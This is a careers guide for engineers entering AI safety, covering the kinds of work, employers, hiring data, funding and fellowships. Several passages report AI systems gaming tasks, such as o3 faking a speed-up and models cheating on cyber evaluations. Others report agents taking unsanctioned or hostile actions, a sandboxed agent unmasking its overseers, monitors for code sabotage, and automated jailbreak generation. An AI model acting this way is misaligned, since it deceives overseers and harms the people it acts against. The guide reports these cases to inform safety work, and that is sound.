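# Careers in AI safety for engineers, compared with founding a company

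## What is AI safety work, and who employs engineers to do it?

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or systems acting against human intentions. People in technical roles build and test methods that make AI systems safer or reveal how they could fail. Those in governance work on the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. Roughly one thousand to a few thousand people work in the field full time. Many are engineers, and much of their work resembles ordinary software engineering, such as maintaining test suites or hardening servers.

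### The harms

The clearest case is misuse, in which someone uses a capable model to attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Both risks feature heavily in the second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced in February 2026. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, pointed in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) to cyberattacks in late 2025 in which a group, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The report also covers job losses, effects on human autonomy and ordinary malfunction, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), so "AI safety" in its widest sense includes much more than catastrophe.

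Loss of control over AI systems is the harm that sets the field apart from ordinary product safety. Benjamin Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* traces the worry to how developers make these systems. Training adjusts a model's parameters, an enormous set of numbers, towards outputs that score well, rather than having developers write its behaviour line by line. Developers can therefore reward conduct that looks good to them but cannot directly reward the motive behind it. Todd gives the example of OpenAI's model o3, which was told to make a program run faster and instead slowed the computer's clock, so that the program only appeared faster. An agent with a longer-term goal and more freedom to act has more ways to cheat like this, some of them much worse.

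By 2026 the evidence no longer came only from contrived tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other systems depend on.

Experts still disagree about how bad things could get. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit that Todd co-founded, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. It also cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. Yann LeCun, a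 prominent AI scientist, has called such fears "preposterous". The tournament figures predate four years of very fast progress, so relying on either now would be a mistake.

### What the work looks like

Most technical jobs are empirical and involve experiments on existing models. Some work is theoretical and closer to mathematics, but 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* notes that it offers fewer jobs.

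In evaluation work, an engineer builds a task, such as a simulated company network with planted weaknesses, puts a model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), lets it work and scores the result. The engineer also reads long transcripts of the model's actions, because a score can mislead badly if nobody checks how the model earned it. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. The engineer must also choose how much computing power to allow. AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability, sometimes enough to alter how fast frontier models seem to be improving, and it later released a tool that stops a run once the estimate is precise enough. Bengio's report says that benchmark results do not reliably predict risk in real use, even when tests are careful, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

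Interpretability is the study of a model's internals, which Todd compares to neuroscience. In a typical experiment, an engineer runs a model on thousands of prompts, records the values inside the network and looks for a pattern that accompanies some behaviour, such as giving an answer despite having information that suggests it is false. The engineer then alters that pattern and reruns the model. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the pattern probably helps cause it. Otherwise, the correlation may have been a coincidence. Engineers spend much of the day handling large quantities of data and getting experiments to run on expensive chips. Researchers hope eventually to build a tool that could show when a system is lying.

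Securing AI systems draws on ordinary security engineering, but the intruder may be the model itself. In early 2026, AISI's engineers put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on their own research platform. Despite their countermeasures, it identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI also has a red team, which attacks systems from outside in order to improve them. The team built an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and used it against the best-defended systems available.

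Technical governance is governance work that needs engineering knowledge. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation group Apollo Research point out that several recent laws and codes, including California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, now address loss of control. Someone has to define that phrase in terms an inspector could check, and the Apollo report tries to do so by distinguishing degrees of lost control. An engineer might also draft testing standards or write part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a given system is safe in a given setting. Audits could add many such jobs. A draft US bill described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* would have the government license outside auditors and require frontier developers to hire them.

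### Who the employers are

The best-known employers are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models. They do not publish how many people they have working on safety, so a Bloomberg columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to estimate it from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported in March 2026 that the firm estimated 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3%. The estimate included temporary fellows and even bug-bounty participants. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called it too low. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true number because safety work is spread across its teams. None of the three companies provided its own figure.

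That quarrel arises partly because "safety" covers two different jobs. A safety researcher takes an open question, such as whether a second model that reads an agent's actions could catch it sabotaging code, and produces a finding or a method. An engineer on production safety makes such a monitor run on every live session, at an acceptable cost and delay and without blocking too many honest users, and fixes it when it breaks at night. This second job resembles reliability or anti-fraud engineering at any large technology firm. Job titles often fail to separate the two, so it helps to ask whether the team produces research results or a running system. The distinction doesn't settle whether either job lowers the overall risk.

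Nonprofit research groups are smaller and have recently grown fast. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced that FAR.AI would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and open a technical governance division. Redwood Research, known for work on controlling models that may not be trustworthy, has been recommended for far more funding. Its chief scientist helped investigate the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

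AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has the clearest public numbers of any government body. It lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and access to leading models before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would get $100 million a year under the draft bill.

Universities employ engineers too, mostly in professors' research groups. 80,000 Hours lists MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as examples, guesses that they pay less than companies and nonprofits, and says that much relevant academic work isn't labelled "safety". For-profit safety firms also employ engineers, and sell products and services such as security testing, filters for deployed models and interpretability tools. Irregular, a security company, has run joint experiments with AISI, and Goodfire works on interpretability.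 Mandatory audits would presumably bring such firms more customers.

### How the field grew

For most of the 2000s, the field was a handful of people at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They argued with one another and with amateurs on online forums, mainly LessWrong and later the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money or effort does the most good, brought recruits and donors. Around 2015 the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, and in 2017 their foundation put $30 million into OpenAI's nonprofit, as Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts.

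Concerns about safety also helped lead to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies people now worry about. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they thought Google's purchase of DeepMind put AI under dangerous corporate control. In 2021 Dario Amodei left OpenAI, which he considered too commercial, and co-founded Anthropic as a more safety-focused rival. Training programmes for newcomers began around the same time.

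Governments became involved in AI safety in 2023, when twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic harm" from frontier models. Britain set up its institute the same year. It had just over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and has roughly tripled in size since. Similar government bodies in several countries now compare testing methods through an international network, which met in Seoul in July 2026.

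### How many people work on it

The widely cited estimates of how many people work on AI safety come from Stephen McAleese. He estimated about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 (300 technical, 100 non-technical) and about 1,100 in September 2025 (600 technical, 500 non-technical), counting two half-time workers as one. McAleese listed every organisation he could find and estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn presence and published work. He called the number for each organisation an intuitive guess.

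Critics replied that this count covers staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It misses academics who do the work under another name, and probably much of the work in Chinese institutes. The company numbers also look low. McAleese credited Anthropic with 40 technical safety staff, while Glass.ai counted 119 six months later. Replacing his figures for the big companies with Glass.ai's total would alone add more than 250 people. He also overcounted in places, by including whole research centres where only a fraction of the work concerns advanced AI, but the undercount seems clearly larger.

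Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise in 2026. Todd estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control research alone, and 80,000 Hours guesses that "a few thousand" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Both figures are rough, but two or three thousand is probably closer to the truth than 1,100. That is still small compared with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity that employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

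### Who pays

Companies pay their own safety staff and do not disclose the budgets. Public pledges are a poor substitute for those figures. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a new safety team, then dissolved the team within a year. Governments fund their own institutes and some outside research. A coalition led by AISI raised £27 million for alignment research and announced its first 60 projects in February 2026.

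Most of the rest comes from philanthropy, mostly from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It spends mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money, but it changed its name as it began to direct more from other donors, which came to over $200 million across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people) in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and as much again in August 2026 alone. It expects the 2026 total to pass $1 billion. The same source reports $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, whom AISI had earlier recruited from industry, and a recommendation of more than $70 million over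 two years for Redwood.

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, gives best-guess funding figures for the main philanthropic funders. Its definitions differ a little from Coefficient's, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
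| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

On these numbers, Coefficient's share of the total drops from nearly three quarters to somewhat over half, so the field still depends heavily on one funder's judgement. The field's funders also have ties to the companies it is supposed to scrutinise. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025 to dispel the appearance of a conflict. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reports in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged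 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* adds that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

### What one more engineer adds

Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. Suppose an evaluation team hires an engineer who finds ten serious flaws a year. If the job would otherwise have stayed empty, the hire adds all ten. If the runner-up would have found eight, the hire adds two, though a full account would also include what both engineers would have done elsewhere.

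Todd argues that an extra person counts for more on a problem that few people work on, because the most valuable tasks are still undone. Coefficient similarly writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, although a funder trying to recruit has reason to say so. Both claims are about the field as a whole. A particular opening at a well-known employer may have a strong runner-up, in which case the engineer adds little beyond what the runner-up would have done.

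## Which skills and backgrounds do employers look for?

The second-best candidate for a job tends to be stronger when more people have the skills it requires. AI safety employers advertise most often for research skills, though AI companies advertise even more often for information security. In interviews, employers say they struggle to find people who can do good work without close supervision. Many technical jobs are open to engineers without a doctorate, and some to engineers who have never worked in machine learning, but few are open to people with no finished work to show.

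### What employers advertise

The largest count of job adverts comes from Weronika Zurek, a field-builder who also reviewed the wider evidence on hiring in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). Zurek analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. The board tags each posting with the main skills it requires, and a posting can have several tags. Research was tagged in 43% of postings, policy in 24.4%, software engineering in 20.7% and information security in 18.7%. Nearly half of the software engineering postings also required research skills.

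The mix varies a lot by type of employer. A dash means that Zurek gave no figure.

| Employer | Postings | Research | Policy | Software engineering | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,654 | 43% | 24.4% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| AI companies | 645 | 37.1% | 14% | 39.2% | 48.7% |
| Universities | 229 | 85.6% | 22.3% | – | 19.7% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 46.6% | 30% | – | – |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48.2% | 54.9% | 23.6% | – |
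| AISI alone | 215 | 54.4% | 39.1% | 33% | – |

Almost half of the postings at AI companies called for information security, far more than called for research. Anthropic posted 253 of the 645, but its figures were close to the group's, so Anthropic alone doesn't explain the result. Universities mostly wanted researchers.

The public-sector figures need more care because AISI, which is unlike other public bodies, supplied more than half of the postings. It accounted for 71 of the 91 public-sector postings that called for software engineering. Elsewhere in the public sector, only 11.7% of postings called for it, while about three quarters called for policy skills. These figures suggest that an engineer who wants to write software for a government safety body can apply to one large employer and several small ones.

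The study has important limits. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks could do a lot of good, and many employers fill jobs, especially senior ones, without advertising. One posting may cover several hires, and an employer may post the same job twice. The tags record only the main skills, so an employer may still value a skill that isn't tagged. Zurek also left many organisations, especially small companies, out of the breakdown by employer. The four main groups in the table account for 1,700 postings, less than half of the total, and for-profit safety firms are largely absent.

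80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, an earlier look at the same board, sorted adverts by experience level. Most were for people with one to nine years of experience, and few were for beginners or senior people. However, 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who would love to hire people with decades of experience, and suspects that these employers don't advertise those jobs publicly.

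### What employers say when asked

MATS runs one of the field's best-known fellowships, a funded, fixed-term programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor. In the last quarter of 2025, it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman did all the interviews and analysis himself. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose which organisations to include, and concentrated on technical work. It calls the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

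In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people who run AI safety organisations described whom they planned to hire, how applicants could build skills and which qualities were hardest to find. The published summary gives almost no counts, so "several" could mean four people or fifteen.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* provides the least evidence of these sources. BlueDot, which runs a free introductory course on AI risk, spoke to at least ten hiring managers and turned their answers into composite profiles. The article's recommendation of BlueDot's own course as a strong signal of motivation deserves less weight because of the conflict of interest.

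Employers in all three exercises wanted evidence that a person can already do the work. MATS found that employers are most persuaded by having worked with the candidate themselves, or by a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who has. Both count for more than publications or interviews, largely because senior staff have little time to supervise a bad hire. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours urged applicants to work in public by sharing projects, writing posts and building useful tools. BlueDot describes the engineer employers want as someone who has shipped good code at a demanding workplace, can turn a vague request into a working system and can help a junior colleague with a tricky bug. BlueDot's hiring managers say years of direct AI safety experience are unnecessary, but they want people who can explain in their own words why the work matters.

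Many of the technical gaps MATS heard about would be familiar at any software company. Employers wanted people who could navigate a large production codebase, understand existing infrastructure quickly and coordinate with other teams. They also wanted people who could tell when a throwaway script will do and when colleagues will depend on the code for years. Deeper training in machine learning still mattered. The hardest skill to cultivate was research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them.

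MATS also found that frontier AI companies usually fill production safety jobs from their existing engineering staff, who already know the company's systems. A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests must not make it worse at coding or following instructions, and outsiders have no good way to practise making such changes. The research teams are more open to outsiders, particularly those who specialise in an area such as evaluating language models.

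The sources seem to disagree about seniority, largely because they asked about different kinds of work. Several leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could be ready after a single course or fellowship, but respondents made an exception for technical AI research. MATS asked mostly about that research and heard demand for people who need little supervision. BlueDot heard the same demand, though its managers would accept a few impressive projects in place of a long career.

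It is more puzzling that none of the three summaries lists information security as a shortage, since it appears throughout the AI companies' job adverts. The 80,000 Hours respondents had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI.

The findings probably differ partly because the sources covered different groups. AI companies posted 46% of the information security jobs in Zurek's data, whereas BlueDot spoke to organisations with fewer than 50 staff and MATS spoke largely to people close to research. Adverts also show how many people employers want to hire, while interviews can show which roles they struggle to fill. A company that needs 30 security engineers will post 30 adverts even if it can easily recruit them from the ordinary technology industry. A small nonprofit that has spent a year looking for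 a research manager may discuss the difficulty in an interview but never post an advert.

The interviews are also less independent of one another than they seem. Zurek warns in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that public information about hiring comes from a handful of sources, especially MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd. MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours all exist partly to bring people into the field, so they have some reason to conclude that it needs more people. Job postings are a better guide to which jobs exist, while the interviews are more useful for understanding why employers choose one applicant over another.

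### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorts people who work on safety research into three types. It introduced these types in a 2024 report by yams, Jones and colleagues, who interviewed 31 senior figures in the field.

Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research programme, and most research engineering is this kind of work. Suppose a team uses one AI model to check another's code for sabotage. An Iterator might generate 300 sabotaged changes, see which ones the monitor misses, alter the monitor's instructions and rerun the whole test that afternoon.

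Connectors start new programmes by linking theory to experiment. On the same team, a Connector might notice that the monitor works only because the other model writes out its reasoning in readable English, and wonder what could replace the monitor if models stopped doing that. The Connector would turn this worry into a crude first experiment and persuade others to pursue it. The 2024 report gives Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris as examples.

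Amplifiers know enough to do useful research but contribute more by managing people and projects. A former engineering manager might discover that two groups are building the same test environment, get them to share one, and make sure computing time is available before the deadline.

In 2024, safety teams at frontier AI companies had a long backlog of experiments to run, so they most wanted experienced Iterators. Small organisations also wanted Iterators. Most of these organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and had little use for a second. One interviewee complained about the number of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Amplifiers became important as an organisation approached 20 staff.

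Iterators were still the first choice in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the daily experimental work. MATS added, in reply to a reader's question, that companies increasingly want a mixture of the two types, or at least Iterators with extremely good research taste.

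Demand for Amplifiers has also grown. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, Kidd says research management is a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety would usually rather do research than manage it. A good project manager who knows something about the research can do the job without being a great researcher. Zurek's data on 349 leadership postings are consistent with this. Just over half called for management skills and only 2.9% for software engineering, although the tags would miss technical knowledge that employers treated as secondary.

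The forecast about Connectors is weaker evidence than the reports of current demand. MATS has not formally checked whether its 2024 findings proved accurate, and the people it interviewed that year disagreed about what the field would need next. An engineer probably loses little by starting as an Iterator, since running many experiments is one of the main ways to develop research taste.

### Does an engineer need a doctorate?

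Engineers usually don't need a doctorate unless they want to lead research. The vast majority of research leads have one, according to 80,000 Hours, and professors always need one. Research engineers often don't have one, and several years as a software or machine learning engineer may prepare them better. A doctorate takes four to six years, and its main benefit is practice in choosing and carrying out one's own research. Some engineers become leads without one by first contributing to other people's projects, and at some large AI companies the roles of research engineer and research lead now overlap.

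About half of Anthropic's technical staff have doctorates, and about half had no machine learning experience before joining, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. These figures cover all technical staff, so the proportions on the safety teams could differ. The company tells people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews. It also says that all of its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author.

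The adverts mostly accept experience in place of a degree. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) sets the minimum at a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience, and says candidates need no formal credentials. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a team that studies whether people can still oversee AI models reliably, lists no degree for either role. Scientists there need hands-on research with language models and the ability to write a good research proposal, while engineers need to build systems that support research. For another alignment job, Anthropic asks for a master's or doctorate "or equivalent experience", which an engineer who has trained models and implemented published research can take literally.

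### How employers test applicants now

80,000 Hours still quotes two simple tests of fit from older career advice. Google DeepMind's safety team once said it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. An Anthropic hiring manager suggested adding a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fixing a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks.

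Neither test appears in the 2026 job adverts from Anthropic, AISI or METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. Coding agents can now do much of the coding that such tests used to measure. Reproducing a paper is still a good way to learn, but applicants should expect to be asked why they got the results they did.

UK AISI now requires both scientists and engineers to be able to direct AI agents and verify the agents' output. It also looks for a record of relevant work, which can include blog posts and other public contributions as well as papers. The selection process can include a technical assessment, research and behavioural interviews, and a final interview with senior leaders.

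METR may give candidates a coding screen and take-home tasks before inviting them to work alongside its staff for about two days, according to METR's *Careers*. It pays for the tests and the trial where visa rules allow. Anthropic has candidates write code live and lets them look things up, but recommends knowing the basic syntax well enough not to lose time.

An older version of Anthropic's advert for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists the same main requirements as the June 2026 version: significant engineering experience, some contribution to empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety research. The advertised salary range rose from $315,000–$340,000 to $350,000–$500,000.

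### Three engineers

Job adverts open and close within weeks, and AISI's deadlines below fell in June and July 2026. The adverts still show what kinds of job an engineer could apply for when a similar one appears.

**A backend engineer with six years' experience** could apply for a good range of jobs immediately, including running evaluations at METR. That job, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, requires strong software engineering, speed and close attention to detail; research taste is a bonus. The engineer would run the tests, connect new models to METR's software and fix whatever slows the process down.

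UK AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* job is for good software engineers who are drawn to security, though they need not have worked in it. Applicants need cloud experience and government clearance, which normally requires having lived in the UK for the past five years. UK AISI is also hiring for a *Research Engineer* to study AI's effects on society. That job requires Python, along with data engineering, machine learning or full-stack web development, and enough knowledge of machine learning to follow recent papers.

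This engineer mainly lacks research experience. Anthropic's alignment team would want some, and AISI's oversight team wants engineers who have worked with language models at scale and supported researchers. Someone who has built agent tools in an ordinary job may already meet part of that requirement. Otherwise, a sensible project would be to rebuild a published evaluation in Inspect (a framework UK AISI mentions in its advert), run it on several open models and publish an explanation of where the scores are misleading. Production safety jobs at frontier AI companies are harder to get directly because those companies prefer internal candidates. The engineer could take an ordinary infrastructure job at one and try to transfer, but might then spend years making AI systems more capable.

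**A security engineer** is the most obvious match for the jobs AI companies advertise. Outside those companies, METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* role requires at least seven years in security, software development or a related field, deep knowledge of cloud permissions, and experience fixing flaws in large production systems. Experience in AI security research is a bonus. The job involves containing frontier models, some unreleased, while they run code they have written. METR advertised $328,000 to $579,000 for it, so BlueDot's warning that small safety organisations can't match big technology companies on pay doesn't always hold. Most UK AISI offers are between £65,000 and £145,000.

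A security engineer who has only done audits or penetration tests may lack the production software experience that both METR and AISI want. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has advertised a role that suits such a person better. It asked for a working understanding of offensive security and a record of output, such as tools, disclosed vulnerabilities, hacking contest results or technical reports. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that few programmes train security specialists for AI safety, so this engineer will probably have to learn on the job or alone how AI agents misbehave.

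**A new graduate** has far fewer options. AISI's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* role is open to junior applicants, but they must have completed at least one substantial research project in AI safety, security or alignment that involved serious engineering and experiment design. It's worth applying with a thesis that fits that description, but most graduates won't have one, and coursework is unlikely to count. Anthropic's alignment team wants significant experience, and the company doesn't currently offer internships.

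The typical graduate also lacks practice in a large shared codebase and has no reference from someone safety employers trust. A fellowship can provide the reference and a research project. An ordinary engineering job gives practice in a large shared codebase. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey repeatedly recommended startups for gaining engineering experience and learning to move fast.

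## By what routes do engineers enter technical research?

The routes to the research experience and references that safety employers want range from a few months of evening study to a doctorate. The least demanding ones fit around a full-time job, so most engineers can find out whether they like the work and are good at it before giving up a salary. Engineers don't have to take the routes in order. One who already meets the requirements of a job advert is better off applying, because an application usually takes hours or days and a fellowship takes months.

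### Studying alone

Self-study suits an employed engineer who is curious but undecided. It is unpaid, and a first finished project might take two or three months of evenings. A good place to start is the curriculum of ARENA, a London bootcamp for engineers moving into alignment work. The full course is free online, according to Larkin's (2026) *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a guide for people outside the usual hiring channels.

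Employers care more about what an engineer has made than what they have read. In *Join the team*, Anthropic asks for direct evidence of ability, such as interesting independent research, an insightful blog post or substantial contributions to open-source software. An engineer could run Petri, an open-source model-auditing tool that came out of Anthropic's fellowship, on two open models. They could then read a few hundred transcripts by hand and publish an account of where the tool's verdicts were wrong, which a hiring manager can judge in ten minutes.

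The main drawback of working alone is having nobody to point out a badly designed experiment or to vouch for the engineer afterwards. Short public events help a little. Larkin lists a weekend hackathon run by Apart and an open challenge from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical research group in Berkeley.

### Short courses and intensive training

BlueDot's free courses are for people who don't yet know the field's main arguments. Its courses on AI strategy and technical safety each take about a week full-time. Participants discuss the material with one another and finish with a better idea of which problems interest them. They don't produce research, and a certificate adds only a little to an application.

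ARENA is much more demanding. It runs in person for four to five weeks and teaches the basics of deep learning, the transformer (the type of network behind language models) and interpretability, with programming exercises throughout. Applicants need good Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA pays for travel, accommodation and meals, but an employed engineer would still need a month's leave.

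It best suits a competent software engineer who has never trained a model or studied its internals. Someone who already works with transformers every day would learn less, and might do better to spend the month on a research project. Participants leave with skills that many fellowship mentors expect, but they still need a piece of research to show.

Security engineers have fewer courses to choose from. Larkin lists an AI Security Bootcamp in San Francisco in January 2027, and M3, a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

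### Part-time projects with a mentor

SPAR and AI Safety Camp let people do research remotely while they keep their jobs. Participants work unpaid on a project for about three months, usually in a small team. AI Safety Camp took applications for its latest teams from 13 to 29 November 2026.

A part-time team project with a mentor is probably the most useful route for an employed engineer, given the time it takes. The mentor sees the engineer's work over several months and can later write a reference, which self-study cannot provide. The team may also produce a paper, a dataset or a set of tests. However, three months of evenings often isn't enough for a publishable result, and some people do two or three such projects before they have one.

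The engineer's choice of project matters a lot. Someone working eight hours a week can produce something useful if the mentor has already chosen a narrow question and has working code. If the team spends its first six weeks deciding what to study, its part-time members may have little to show at the end.

### Full-time fellowships

Full-time fellowships suit people who already program well and have some evidence that they can do research. Most last between ten weeks and five months. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship and Astra in its most advanced group, for people who have done substantial preparation. Its author grouped the programs with help from Claude and calls the placements somewhat "vibes based", but few people in the field would dispute where these four are placed.

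The table covers the latest rounds, most of which have closed. MATS, Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) and Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that runs Astra, publish most of their own terms. Larkin is the source for ARENA, LASR Labs and ERA, and for Astra's length and the MATS Residency's pay. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* gives the stipends for Anthropic's September round.

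| Programme | Dates or length | Pay | Other support | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot courses | About a week | None | Free tuition | Online |
| ARENA 9.0 | 5 October–6 November 2026 | None listed | Travel, visa costs, accommodation, meals | London |
| SPAR and AI Safety Camp | About 3 months, part-time | None | Mentoring | Remote |
| MATS, Winter 2027 | 19 January–10 April 2027 | $1,600 a week | Housing, travel, weekday meals; up to $16,000 a month for computing | Berkeley or London |
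| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | About $15,000 a month for computing | Berkeley, London or remote |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Up to $15,000 a month for computing | Berkeley; small London hub |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026–5 February 2027 | Monthly stipend | Credits for OpenAI's models | Berkeley or remote |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total | Food, office space, travel support | London |
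| ERA | 18 January–26 March 2027 | Stipend | Meals, transport, visas, research expenses | Cambridge, UK |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata | Computing budget | San Francisco preferred |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Computing; up to $25,000 for relocation | Berkeley, London or Washington |

Pivotal is another fellowship of this kind. Anthropic's American stipend works out to about $200,000 a year and MATS's to about $83,000, but MATS also provides housing, which closes part of the gap for someone who isn't still paying rent elsewhere.

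Fellows usually produce a paper, and sometimes a tool or dataset. One group of Anthropic fellows used AI agents to find $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in blockchain contracts and two previously unknown software flaws. Others open-sourced a method for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. At LASR Labs, small teams each take one project from conception to publication, which may suit an engineer who would rather not choose a research question alone.

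Fellows can work with a company's researchers without working on its systems. OpenAI's fellows have no access to internal systems, and Business Today reports that Anthropic's mainly use open models and public interfaces. This makes the results easier to publish, but fellows learn less about what a permanent job at the company would be like.

USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its outputs), and a track on economics and policy. The reinforcement learning and systems tracks want people with strong engineering skills, so they may appeal most to engineers, but some of the work could be capabilities work, whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable. Anyone applying for safety reasons should ask what past fellows on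 their chosen track worked on.

### A fellowship from the inside

MATS applicants first choose one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research or systems security. Those who pass the first stage then choose among the streams in each track. A stream is built around the research agenda of one mentor or a small team of them. Mentors rank the applicants, and applicants rank the streams. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a matching process then uses both rankings to give each successful applicant a single offer.

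How a fellow gets a project depends on the stream. In the stream run by Anthropic's researchers, mentors pitch their ideas at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows try out projects for about a week, submit their preferences, and begin an assigned project in the second week. Other mentors decide the topic before fellows arrive. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to choose but "will not debug code".

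Suppose a backend engineer joins the stream that builds realistic tests of defensive cybersecurity. The mentors have chosen that direction, and the engineer decides how to carry it out. In the first two weeks, the engineer might build three simulated networks that an intruder has already entered, and ask several models to find out how the intruder got in. If every model solved the second network within a minute, the engineer might find from the transcripts that a file name gives the answer away. The engineer would rebuild the task, and would then have a better question to investigate, which is how many published tests of this kind leak their answers in the same way.

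Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages between meetings. Mentors at ARC often give two or three hours a week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, whose job is to keep the project moving. The manager might notice that a fellow has spent ten days polishing code for an experiment that may not matter, or help the fellow prepare a conference submission.

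About halfway through, fellows normally submit a research plan. For the cybersecurity project, the fellow would state the question, describe the early results and specify which result would show that the idea was wrong. At the end, fellows present their work at a symposium that other people in the field attend. Recent cohorts have presented posters.

Fellows can then apply to continue for six or twelve months. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and poster, and accepts about 80% of applicants. The extension starts roughly two weeks after the main programme and pays $7,680 a month. Fellows can work in Berkeley, London or Washington, or remotely if their mentor agrees.

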